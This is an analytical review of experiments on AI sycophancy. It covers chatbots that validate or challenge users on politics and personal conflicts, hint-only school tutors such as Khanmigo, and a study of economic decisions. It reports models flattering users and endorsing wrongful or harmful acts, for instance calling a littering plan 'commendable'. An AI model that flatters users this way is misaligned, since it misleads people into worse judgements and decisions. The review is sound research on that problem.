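*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 3,285 people. In the first, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with the default assistant, some with a version told to validate their views, and some with a "disagreeable" version told to question their beliefs and open them to other perspectives. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

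Talking to the agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and talking to the disagreeable one did the reverse. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that extremity rose by 2.68 percentage points with the agreeable chatbot and fell by 2.28 with the disagreeable one, compared with the control group. Certainty rose by 4.04 points with the agreeable chatbot. These shifts are small and followed one brief conversation. They also don't measure accuracy, since a less extreme opinion is not necessarily more accurate.

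Naveed and Fain's null result for opinions doesn't contradict this. They recorded opinions on a five-point scale, where a shift of 2.68% of the range is about a tenth of one step. With only about 50 people per persona, they were unlikely to detect an effect that small. Their raw figures are in the same direction, with opinions moving further from neutral in 19% of discussions with the candid persona and 28% of those with the default.

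People enjoyed the agreeable chatbots more and consistently chose to interact with them over the disagreeable ones. Of the evidence from these three studies, this choice comes closest to churn, because people picked one assistant over another instead of just rating the one they were given. But they made the choice in an experiment, where they had no work at stake and weren't already in the habit of using one of the assistants.

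Participants also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. They had a point about the disagreeable ones, which were designed to question whatever the user believed and would challenge a well-founded view as readily as a mistaken one. But they missed that the agreeable chatbots were equally one-sided in the other direction. An assistant that objected only when the evidence called for it might seem less biased, but Rathje and colleagues didn't test one.

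The default version of GPT-4o did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the default was a later and smaller OpenAI model, and it strongly tended to agree with users. Default behavior therefore varies between models, and a comparison with one default assistant may not hold for another.

### Bluntness or contradiction

None of these studies establishes whether people object to a candid assistant's manner or to being contradicted, mainly because their system prompts changed several things at once. A company can fix the first problem by making the assistant more polite, but politeness can only partly fix the second.

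Naveed and Fain told their candid persona to disagree where appropriate, but also to "skip unnecessary praise and filler" and to stop once it had made its point. They told both agreeable personas to be warm. Although they also told the candid persona to be respectful, its ratings suffered most on respect, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of agreement from that of tone. They could have tested this by adding a persona that objected as often as the candid one but was as warm as the default. If its satisfaction score had been near the default's 4.4, they could have attributed the candid persona's 3.8 to bluntness, and if it had been near 3.8, to disagreement.

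Chatbots designed to differ in sycophancy often differ in other ways too. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots designed to be more or less sycophantic. The two kinds differed most in uncritical agreement (d = 2.17), as intended, but almost as much in obsequiousness (d = 1.85), and somewhat in excitement (d = 0.46). Anyone who preferred one kind could have been responding to any of these three differences.

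In their third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, Rathje and colleagues partly separated the effects of facts and validation. Some of the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots supplied facts about the issue, while others only validated or challenged the user. When the chatbots supplied facts, the agreeable one left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable one did, but there was no such difference without facts. Enjoyment depended instead on validation. An assistant may therefore be able to give people unwelcome facts and keep them reasonably happy if it validates something else. However, no group in the experiment got that combination, and "validation" here still includes both a kind manner and taking the user's side.

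There is some evidence that agreement appeals to people even without warmth. In research described in the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, Yuan Sun and Ting Wang found that people often saw an AI as more authentic when it subtly moved its position toward theirs. Sun says people can often recognise excessive flattery, but a shift of opinion in a neutral tone is much harder to detect. If agreement does appeal to people on its own, a candid assistant that matched its competitors' tone would still be at some disadvantage.

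In the debugging experiment, by contrast, students liked the candid chatbot about as much as the agreeable one. Bo and colleagues had not told the candid chatbot to be blunt, and their example of its style opens with "Great idea, but let's correct some misconceptions". A program that classifies sentiment did find differences in tone between the two chatbots' replies to mistaken questions. The task may matter more than the tone, because a student who wants a program to work has a reason to welcome a correction, while someone defending a view on gun control may not.

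The ratings are even harder to interpret because neither Bo and colleagues nor Naveed and Fain, whose default assistant leaned toward the user, included a neutral assistant. The 0.64-point gap in satisfaction could therefore exist because objections lowered satisfaction, because agreement raised it, or both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares agreeable and challenging assistants with a neutral one because affirming people and challenging them may have separate effects.

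Politeness can also hide the disagreement. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), most people correctly recognised whether a political chatbot had agreed with them, but they were worse at this when it had disagreed, particularly if it was on their own political side. The researchers suggest that its respectful tone may have made the disagreement less obvious. Their main results held among people who had clearly recognised the chatbot's position, but an assistant giving advice also has to get through to people who miss the disagreement. The meal-kit user, for example, might miss the warning in a gentle reply about "margins to keep an eye on" and launch the business.

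## School tutors that withhold the answer

When pupils ask for the solution, some AI tutors for schools give a hint or ask a question. This adds friction, as did the designs that made adults decide before seeing a machine's advice, but pupils encounter it in real lessons and can often get the answer from a general chatbot instead. Researchers can therefore use schools to test whether friction helps people learn and whether it drives them away.

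### GPT-4 in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school pupils. It took place in about fifty mathematics classes in Turkey in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chat, some with a version that gave hints, and some without AI. The pupils later took an exam on the same material without AI.

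The ordinary chat raised practice grades by 48% and the hint tutor by 127%. On the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chat scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. Hints prevented most of this harm, but KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* points out that pupils who had used the hint tutor did no better than those without AI.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils with the ordinary chat used it as a "crutch". The exam, like the MIT tests of news judgement without a chatbot, is only indirect evidence about overreliance. Still, a pupil who has not learned a method would find it hard to notice when an AI gets it wrong.

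Pupils who had used AI were also too optimistic about their learning, even the high achievers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where Bastani works. They may have taken a practice grade that more than doubled as a sign of progress. Practice grades were also higher with the hint tutor, so a pupil comparing the tools would have had reason to prefer it. But the researchers assigned the tools, so the experiment did not test which one pupils would have chosen.

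Judging by the exam results, pupils who leave the hint tutor for a general chatbot would end up worse off than before only if their school previously had no AI. On a scale where pupils without AI score 100, those with the ordinary chat scored 83 and those with the hint tutor about 100. A school that replaces the ordinary chat with the hint tutor would therefore gain about 17 points for each pupil who stays with it, and a pupil who leaves would return to 83. A school that had no AI would gain nothing on the exam by adding the hint tutor, and would lose about 17 points for each pupil who gets used to asking an AI and then moves to one that gives answers.

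These figures date from 2023. Current models make fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did, so an ordinary chat would probably raise practice grades more today and make copying more tempting. Later research has not overturned the main finding. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2026 review by Fesler and colleagues at Stanford, which concludes that AI often improves pupils' work while they have it, but that evidence on what they can do without it is limited and mixed.

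Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that the Turkish pupils may have lost interest in the hint tutor once they realised it would not give them the answers. That is hard to reconcile with their practice grades, which more than doubled, though pupils can follow hints without thinking much about them.

### Two years with Khanmigo

Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that Harvard undergraduates learned about twice as much from an AI physics tutor as from a well-designed class, as measured by a test taken immediately afterwards. In that experiment, the tutor replaced the class. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied what happens when pupils have to start the conversation themselves.

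The researchers tested Khanmigo, a tutor from the practice platform Khan Academy. It asks guiding questions without giving answers. In 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, the researchers randomly chose which grades would use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades kept their usual mix of teacher-led practice, worksheets and software without a chatbot. The trial ran for two school years.

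Pupils in the chosen grades gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, a small effect. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, stresses a larger figure from the same paper, the researchers' estimate of 0.14 standard deviations for a pupil who took part for a full year.

Neither figure isolates the tutor's effect, because no group in the trial used Khan Academy without it. To estimate the effect of practice alone, Oreopoulos and Low used a separate, non-randomised study of the platform without AI. In that study, the estimated gain per hour of practice was 0.0047 standard deviations on average and 0.0086 in the most efficient classrooms. The Tennessee estimate, 0.0072, falls between the two. The tutor may therefore have added little, but the trial did not test this directly.

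Pupils' usage records for Khanmigo are firmer evidence. For 563 pupils in the second year, the researchers matched every message to a log of exercises. Of these pupils, 96% messaged the tutor at least once, but the median pupil did so on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Even these figures count a click on a suggested prompt as a message.

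| What pupils sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| **Short answers to the tutor's own questions** | 39.4% |
| **Clicks on suggested prompts** | 24.2% |
| **A mathematical question or a step of reasoning** | 14.5% |
| **Minimal replies such as "idk", and requests for the answer** | 12.6% |
| **Off-topic messages** | 9.3% |

Short answers may be a sign of low effort, or pupils may give them because the tutor asks short questions. Requests for the answer made up at most an eighth of messages. One pupil demanded it because they saw no point in redoing a problem they had already got wrong. The low share doesn't prove that pupils were content with hints, because those who knew the tutor would refuse may not have bothered to ask.

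### What was one click away

The click in the paper's title opened Khanmigo, not an easier chatbot. For most of the trial, Khanmigo was an icon on the exercise page, and Oreopoulos and Low's point is that most pupils usually didn't take even that small step toward help. Having to click was probably not the main obstacle, because when Khan Academy made the tutor open by default in January 2026, the researchers found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it.

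The trial provides no evidence that pupils switched to a more agreeable product, because the logs cover only Khan Academy and would not record the use of another chatbot. Some pupils may have used one, but they worked in small groups led by a teacher or specialist, which probably made it harder. They could also ignore Khanmigo without replacing it, by guessing again or moving to another exercise.

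Oreopoulos and Low mainly blame weak motivation. Asking for help takes effort now and may only help later, and struggling pupils are the least likely to ask unprompted. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news outlet, that the tutor is ready for a "keen, engaged student" but that most pupils don't use it that way. Design may matter too. Khan Academy's leaders have said pupils often struggled to come up with the questions a chatbot needs, and the researchers wonder whether adding voice or a memory of each pupil's work would help.

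A third possibility is that pupils disliked being refused the answer. The trial could not test this because it had no group using a version of Khanmigo that gave answers on request. If such a group had used the tutor far more, the refusals would be the likely reason for low use. Equally low use would suggest that the cause was motivation or design.

Among pupils still attending the sessions, use of the tutor held at about 2.6 chats a week through the second year, which counts against the idea that pupils grew steadily more fed up with it. This is closer to a measure of churn than anything in the laboratory experiments, although use was low from the start and the pupils attending changed over the year. Weekly practice time rose from 42 to 48 minutes over the same period, so pupils relied on the tutor less per minute of practice.

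Even if pupils did dislike being refused answers, they might not dislike disagreement. When a pupil makes a mistake on Khan Academy, the exercise marks it wrong and Khanmigo leaves the pupil to work out why. With the meal-kit plan, a tutor like Khanmigo would ask how much a customer brings in over four boxes, and a user who ignored the question would learn nothing. A candid assistant would show the loss whether or not the user replied. Low engagement therefore undermines a tutor that withholds answers more than an assistant that voices objections.

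### When the tutor does not wait to be asked

Pupils in the Khanmigo trial had to practise but could choose whether to consult the tutor. The requirement led them to practise for an average of about 30 minutes a week, whereas the median American user of Khan Academy does only a few hours a year, but it did not lead to much conversation with the tutor.

Pupils can also use a tutor far less than they are required to. LA School Report describes a Stanford study of another AI tutoring programme, in which pupils were expected to complete two 30-minute sessions a week but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

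In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos and colleagues tested a more proactive tutor in the same Tennessee district. Nearly 7,000 pupils spent one class period in March 2026 on the practice platform NUMI, which gave each of them two exercises on a single topic. Half had no AI and saw a worked solution when they got a question wrong. For the other half, an AI tutor stepped in after the first mistake, named the likely misconception and led the pupil through the solution with questions. Pupils could skip this help, but they didn't have to ask for it. After later mistakes, the tutor alternated between this kind of help and a review of the solution.

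This tutor's approach is closer to candid disagreement than Khanmigo's, because the tutor tells the pupil what they have probably misunderstood. The study is also a more direct test of withholding, because the comparison group got the solution immediately.

The researchers separately required half the pupils to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. They expected this to give pupils a reason to use the tutor's help, since copying one answer would not get them past the next question. The table compares pupils under this requirement.

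| | Worked solution only | AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| **Next attempt correct after a mistake** | 32% | 40% |
| **Further attempts needed for a correct answer** | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| **Minutes needed for a correct answer** | 5.3 | 8.2 |
| **Correct a week later on a question like those in the first exercise** | 37.0% | 40.2% |

Pupils with the tutor needed fewer attempts but more time to recover from mistakes. The first three rows are not a clean comparison, because the tutor also changed which pupils made mistakes. The last row avoids that problem, but its difference could be due to chance (p = 0.065), and the tutor had no detectable effect on the test as a whole. The tutor also made no detectable difference to what pupils remembered when they were free to move on without three correct answers.

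Pupils with the tutor worked more slowly, so they also covered less. Under the three-in-a-row rule, 68% of pupils without the tutor reached a fifth question in the first exercise, and the tutor lowered that share by about 10 percentage points. A teacher with only one period may reasonably decide that a small, uncertain gain on the first exercise is not worth missing part of the second.

Pupils under the rule received an average of 2.3 of the tutor's walkthroughs in that single period, and 42% typed at least one substantive mathematical message. That looks like much heavier use than Khanmigo got, but the comparison doesn't show that requiring use made the difference. Walkthroughs appeared automatically, so they can't be counted like messages pupils chose to send. The Khanmigo pupils were also in remedial sessions and had months to tire of the tutor, while whole classes used NUMI for one lesson,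 when it was new to them. A proper test would randomly assign pupils to required or optional use of the same tutor and follow both groups for at least a term.

Still, the contrast may explain why opening Khanmigo by default changed so little. Even with the chat window open, pupils had to start the conversation themselves, whereas NUMI started it as soon as they made a mistake. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to activate automatically throughout practice, but the new version reached schools only after the Tennessee trial ended.

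## Advice on personal conflicts: agreeable, neutral and candid assistants compared

Unlike a mathematics exercise, a personal conflict has no known right answer against which to check an assistant's advice, and the assistant usually hears only one side. People still ask for advice on such conflicts, and some act on it. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose AI that plays along"), describes a South Korean survey of 1,019 people who had recently used generative AI. Of these, 44% had used it for mental health or counselling, and 18% of that group said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on its advice.

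Three research groups have tested how an assistant's style affects people who bring it personal problems. All three found that people like agreement, but only one included a neutral assistant.

### How often models side with the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues first compared 11 models with human advisers in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026). They collected 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered, and put them to the models. A program sorted the replies into those that openly endorsed what the user had done or planned, those that openly declined to, and those that did neither. The researchers excluded the last group and calculated the share of endorsements among the rest.

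Their abstract reports that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* changed this to "49 percent more likely". The figure is a difference in percentage points, although both wordings suggest a ratio. People endorsed the user in 39.1% of the replies that took a side. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list shares of 77.2% to 94.3% for the models, with an average of about 87%. The models therefore endorsed users about 2.2 times as often as people did, whereas a 49% relative increase would have put their average at only 58%. The Decoder, a technology news site, correctly describes the chart in Science as showing the models 38 to 55 percentage points above the human baseline.

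The size of the gap depends heavily on excluding replies that took no side, which made up 57 to 86% of each model's replies and 69% of the human ones. With these included, the counts in the earlier version imply that models openly endorsed the user in about 25% of replies, roughly twice the human rate of 12%. Models openly declined to endorse the user in about 3% of replies, roughly a sixth of the human rate of 19%. The human replies may be blunter than a friend's would be, since many were the most popular answers on a public forum.

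In the other two sets of requests, the users' behaviour was harder to defend. One set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had blamed the writer in every case, but models took the writer's side in 51% of them on average. One writer had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree because the park had no bins. The top human reply explained that parks leave out bins so that visitors will take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

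The last set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a signature. On average, models endorsed the acts in 47% of replies that took a side, but the rate was 22% for Qwen and 71% for DeepSeek. Companies could evidently build models that endorsed such acts much less often than competing models did. The tests date from March to August 2025, and newer models have since replaced those tested, so the figures don't describe current models.

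### Three experiments on being in the wrong

The same researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas adapted from the Reddit forum. In one dilemma, the narrator tells relatives about a pregnancy at the home of a sister-in-law who miscarried three weeks earlier. The forum had blamed the narrator in all four, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read either GPT-4o's reassuring reply or a version rewritten to side with the forum.

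In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat with GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model either to approve or to disapprove of what the person had done. The table shows how the two groups differed.

| | Imagined dilemma, varying tone | Imagined dilemma, varying stated author | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 804 | 801 | 800 |
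| **Felt in the right (1 to 7)** | +2.04 (62% higher) | +1.53 (43% higher) | +1.04 (25% higher) |
| **Willing to repair the relationship (1 to 7)** | −1.45 (28% lower) | −1.03 (21% lower) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

Willingness to repair the relationship covered apologising, trying to make things better and changing one's own behaviour. The effects were much smaller in the live chat, perhaps because people have firmer views about their own quarrels than about a paragraph they have just read. The live chat better reflects ordinary use, and one conversation there still moved people's sense of being in the right by one point.

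Participants in the imagined dilemmas also wrote a message to the other person. Cheng and colleagues report that 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one. Writing an apology is closer to real behaviour than answering a survey question. But nobody received these messages, and the researchers had asked participants to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, which encouraged them to repeat the verdict they had just read.

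The agreeable chatbot may have had this effect by keeping attention on the user. In the live chats, it raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than the disapproving chatbot did.

People nevertheless rated agreeable replies 9 to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the agreeable assistant more, rating it 6 to 8% higher for competence and 6 to 9% higher for integrity. They rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions about 13% higher, a difference of 0.61 points on a seven-point scale in the live chat. Those two figures imply an average of about 4.7 for the disapproving assistant, so people who had spent eight turns with an assistant that told them they were in the wrong still leaned slightly towards using it again.

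These experiments also help separate the effects of bluntness and contradiction, which Naveed and Fain could not do. In the live chat, both versions had the same instruction to be polite, respectful and empathic, so the 0.61-point difference probably comes mainly from the verdict. In one of the experiments with imagined dilemmas, half the replies of each kind had a warm, casual tone, which made no detectable difference to how far they changed people's judgement.

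However, a warm tone may have made disagreement less likely to put users off. In the earlier version, agreement raised return intention by 0.83 points when the tone was machine-like but only about 0.26 when it was warm. The evidence for that difference was borderline, and the difference was no longer significant after the correction for multiple outcomes in the Science paper. If the smaller figure is right, a company could test warm objections again and lose few users.

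### An assistant that disapproves whatever the facts

The disapproving chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". It did not weigh the case, so it was not a candid assistant in the ordinary sense. In the imagined dilemmas, people on the forum had at least judged the actions wrong too. For the live chats, however, the researchers sought ambiguous conflicts in which either side might have a point, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party. The chatbot therefore presumably condemned some people who had done nothing wrong.

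The live experiment therefore cannot show which assistant improved people's judgement, because feeling less in the right is an improvement only for someone who was in the wrong. The imagined dilemmas come closer to measuring overreliance, since they include a reply that most people would call wrong and show how far readers followed it. However, the disapproving reply was never the wrong one. The researchers could have added dilemmas in which the forum had cleared the narrator, to see whether disapproval also made people apologise when they had done nothing wrong.

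The experiments also had no neutral group, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from approval and how much from disapproval. Naveed and Fain's ratings have the same problem. Adding a neutral assistant is not straightforward, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

A later experiment suggests that disapproval caused part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 1,099 people considered conflicts with the help of either an agreeable or a neutral assistant. After one conversation, those with the agreeable assistant did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those with the neutral one. The outcomes differed from those Cheng and colleagues measured, so this is not a failed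 replication. But it fits their observation about neutral replies. If people take "here are some considerations" to mean "you did nothing wrong", an assistant that merely stops taking the user's side will do little to improve their judgement.

The comparison with a disapproving assistant is still useful to a company, because default assistants in 2025 behaved much like the agreeable one. Cheng and colleagues fed the live conversations to unmodified versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 and found that they endorsed the user at nearly the same rates as the agreeable chatbot. The experiment therefore gives a rough idea of what would happen if a company replaced its default assistant with one much harsher than most users would want.

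### Relationship problems and the default assistant

Hall and Hart tested a default assistant in a study that Computers in Human Behavior published online in October 2026. According to Lee, each of the 438 participants picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One affirmed their view, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with its default behavior unchanged.

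People who talked to the agreeable chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more willing to use it again. Those who talked to the candid one felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth, which Hall and Hart take as a sign of mental effort.

Neither result shows that candour led to better decisions, because Hall and Hart didn't measure whether anyone handled the relationship problem better afterwards. Feeling that one has learned is a poor measure of learning. The Turkish pupils, for example, overestimated what an AI had taught them. Longer messages are harder to fake, but people have more to explain when a chatbot has just contradicted them, and they may use the extra words to defend their original view.

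Liking, enjoyment and effort were about the same with the default assistant as with the agreeable one. Similarly, Naveed and Fain found that making their default assistant more agreeable did not make it more satisfying. Lee's article gives the direction of the differences Hall and Hart found but not their size, so they cannot be compared with the 13% that Cheng and colleagues found.

Lee suggests that a chatbot that disagrees with its users might earn their trust over months of use, even if they like it less after one conversation. A single session cannot test this.

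### Three weeks with one assistant

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports the longest experiment on this question. The researchers assigned 1,364 American adults to an agreeable, neutral or candid assistant, or to no AI. They asked those with an assistant to have 12 conversations over three weeks, choosing from 16 topics. The topics concerned possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, so an objection would often have been justified.

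All three assistants ran on the same GPT-4o model with the same instructions on tone. Because the model tends to agree with users even without instructions to do so, a second pass removed validating phrases from the neutral assistant's drafts. The candid assistant had the same system prompt as the neutral one, plus a hidden earlier exchange in which the user asked it to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning. That request is much closer to candid disagreement than an instruction to find the user immoral.

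People consistently felt better understood by the agreeable assistant than by either of the others, and they found its conversations more helpful and felt better after them. Over the three weeks, they felt increasingly understood by both the agreeable and the neutral assistant, and the increase was faster with the agreeable one, even though the software kept no memory of earlier chats. The paper's planned comparisons were all between the agreeable assistant and one of the other two, so they do not establish whether people minded candour more than neutrality.

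People with the agreeable assistant felt more certain of their views than people with the candid one, but not detectably more certain than people with the neutral one. The agreeable and neutral groups also did not differ in intellectual humility, or willingness to admit they might be wrong. Together with the experiment on blame, these results suggest that people become less sure of themselves when an assistant objects, but not when it merely withholds praise. A neutral assistant may therefore be somewhat less appealing than an agreeable one without making people doubt themselves much more.

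The neutral assistant still had some advantages over the agreeable one. The agreeable assistant's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the advice from either alternative, and people were more inclined to act on it. By the first section's arithmetic, this is the worst combination, because the assistant gives more bad advice and people follow a larger share of it, though people who intend to act on advice may not do so. Candour also had a drawback. People were less inclined to act on the candid assistant's advice, which is underreliance where that advice was sound.

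By the end of the study, people with the agreeable assistant were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than in the neutral group, a small effect (d = 0.19). They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. The researchers suggest that people hold their friends to a higher standard once they have an effortless listener.

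### Who dropped out

About 16% of people in the three AI groups did not complete all 12 sessions. Dropout did not differ significantly between the styles (p = 0.36), and it was not noticeably higher among people whose assistant questioned their reasoning than among people whose assistant kept telling them they were right. Of the experiments on style described so far, this one comes closest to observing users leaving an assistant.

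The result is weaker than it looks, partly because of the trial's size. With roughly 340 people per group, the reported test statistic corresponds to a spread of about four percentage points between the styles that lost the most and the fewest people. Chance alone would often produce a spread that large, and the trial could easily have missed a real difference of five points.

The trial gives a cautious product manager little reassurance because it cannot rule out a loss of five points in three weeks. If candour made an extra 5% of the remaining users leave every three weeks, that alone would leave only about 41% after a year. The 59% who had left would exceed the 57% break-even share in the first invented example at the start.

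The participants also had reasons to stay that ordinary users lack. The researchers paid them a median of about $12 an hour, plus $10 for finishing all 12 sessions, so anyone who quit because they found the candid assistant tiresome would have given up money. The trial also offered no way to switch to a more agreeable assistant.

Payment may also have affected the dropouts. People leave paid studies because they fall ill, go on holiday or decide the work isn't worth the money, and anyone who missed even one session counted as not completing. If most of the 16% who dropped out had reasons like these, the rate would hardly vary with the assistant's style, however much people disliked being challenged. The group without AI lost 10%, but it only had to fill in surveys at the start and end, so its lower rate probably reflects the lighter workload more than the absence of AI.

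The dropout figures do at least show that people would put up with candour for modest pay. An employer or school that chooses an assistant for its staff or pupils is in a similar position to the researchers, since the assistant's users do not choose it themselves. The trial is therefore more encouraging for such a buyer than for a company that sells to individuals.

### Choosing between three styles

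Unlike the trial, the final experiment in the same paper let people choose among the assistants. Each of 500 participants described a personal problem and had a three-turn conversation about it with each of the three assistants, which were labeled only with letters. They then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to.

A majority of people, 273 (54.6%), chose the agreeable assistant, which leaves 227 for the other two. The reported test statistic (χ² = 103.35) fits only one division of those 227, into groups of 125 (25.0%) and 102 (20.4%). It is unclear from the statistic which group chose the candid assistant, so either 20.4% or 25.0% of people preferred it to both of the others. Neither the topic nor the order in which people tried the assistants made a detectable difference.

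If the market had only an agreeable and a candid product, people who liked the neutral assistant best would have to choose between them. The agreeable product would attract between about 55% and 80% of users, depending on how that group split. Both products would have enough users to support a business, although the candid one would have fewer. Existing users would leave a candid assistant at a lower rate than these shares suggest, because the participants had no saved conversations or subscription to give up.

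People who chose the agreeable assistant were more likely than others to give as a reason that it understood them best. They were also more likely than people who chose the candid assistant to say that theirs was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the candid assistant more often said that its advice was the most objective.

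The results of an earlier experiment in the paper, with 391 people, are consistent with this. After discussing a personal situation, people rated the agreeable assistant well above the neutral one for recognising their strengths (d = 0.73) and for showing understanding and care (d = 0.54). They rated the two about the same for practical advice and new perspectives (d = 0.07).

Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that people rated agreeable replies higher for overall quality. People may count feeling understood as part of quality when they give a single rating, but separate it from usefulness when asked about each. If so, a company that collects only one satisfaction score will tend to mistake comfort for good advice. A candid assistant could also try to overcome much of its disadvantage by showing that it understands the user's situation before it objects. None of these experiments compared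 such an assistant with an equally understanding one that agreed.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to correct sycophancy, and they call for regulation. That conclusion depends on people preferring agreement in general, but Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found no preference for greater sycophancy across 30 kinds of decision. Personal conflicts may be unusual, since people want comfort when they ask about them but not when they ask about a spreadsheet.

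### Dependence and observed return

Cheng and colleagues use the word "dependence" in their title, but they measured trust and whether people intended to return after a single conversation or reply. A person can intend to return to an adviser without depending on it. Dependence would involve more, such as being unable to handle a quarrel without the assistant, consulting it more often than is useful, or giving up other sources of advice.

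The three-week trial came closer to measuring overreliance, because participants repeatedly reported whether they would rather turn to the assistant or to someone close to them. Even people with the agreeable assistant slightly preferred friends and family. The trial fixed the number of conversations at 12, so it could not show whether agreement made people use an assistant more often. It also did not test how well people handled a new problem alone, which the MIT researchers did test with fake news.

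A person can look up the answer to a factual question, but for a personal one the nearest equivalent is to ask somebody else. In another experiment from the same paper, 592 people discussed a problem with an agreeable or a neutral assistant and then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those with the agreeable assistant felt slightly more strongly that they had already talked it through enough (d = 0.26) and expected to need slightly more effort to make the other person understand (d = 0.18). If those feelings led people to skip the second conversation, they would lose the check most likely to catch the assistant's mistakes. The researchers measured expectations before any such conversation took place, so it is unknown whether people did skip it.

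People favoured the agreeable assistant when researchers asked whether they would return or let them choose among styles. But when they had to return, three weeks with the candid assistant did not detectably increase dropout. The same people might prefer the agreeable assistant when they can choose it but tolerate the candid one when they cannot. The payments could also have hidden a real difference in willingness to return.

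An experiment could separate these explanations by giving each person free access to one style of assistant for several months, without paying them per conversation, and recording how often they opened it and what else they used. If the candid group used their assistant less, the researchers would also need to know where those people sought advice instead. The company would count someone who turned to a sister as a lost user, but that person may well get better advice.

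## Thirty economic decisions and 102 models: a test of whether the market rewards flattery

People who ask an assistant about a quarrel tend to prefer one that takes their side. If they also wanted agreement when choosing an investment or estimating a tax bill, competing companies would have a reason to make each new model more agreeable than the last. The strongest evidence against this comes from a paper by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann, last revised in October 2026. They tested how a sycophantic chatbot affects people's decisions, whether people want more flattery than they already get, and whether companies are supplying more of it.

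In the March 2026 experiment, 1,510 American adults each completed ten of 30 decision tasks. Another research team had assembled the tasks, mostly from suggestions by leading experimental economists, so Conlon and Schwardmann could not pick ones that suited a particular result.

### One decision from start to finish

One of the tasks is a version of the *dictator game*. A participant has $3 and can send any part of it to a stranger. The researchers double whatever the participant sends, but the stranger has a 10% chance of getting nothing. Before deciding, the participant states a leaning, either "Send little or nothing" or "Send a substantial amount".

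The experiment then randomly assigns participants to three groups. One group goes straight to the decision. The second spends about three minutes discussing it with a default-style chatbot, GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 with a short prompt asking for friendly, concise replies. The third talks to the same models with an added instruction to help people feel confident in the choice they are leaning toward. The paper labels this agreeable version "More Sycophantic". Everyone then decides how much to send.

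The default-style chatbot was already sycophantic. For each task, the researchers listed considerations on both sides, such as the wish to be generous or the risk of losing the money, and used another AI model to record which ones the chatbot raised. The default chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that favoured the user's leaning. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user, compared with 77% for the agreeable version.

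Many researchers fear that such a chatbot will push people further in the direction they already lean. *Convergence* is the opposite: people who leaned opposite ways end up closer together than they would have without the chat. Suppose that without a chat, people who lean towards generosity send $1.90 on average and the others send $0.60. If the averages after a chat are $1.75 and $0.75, the gap has shrunk from $1.30 to $1.00, and choices have converged. (These amounts are invented.)

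### What the chats did to decisions

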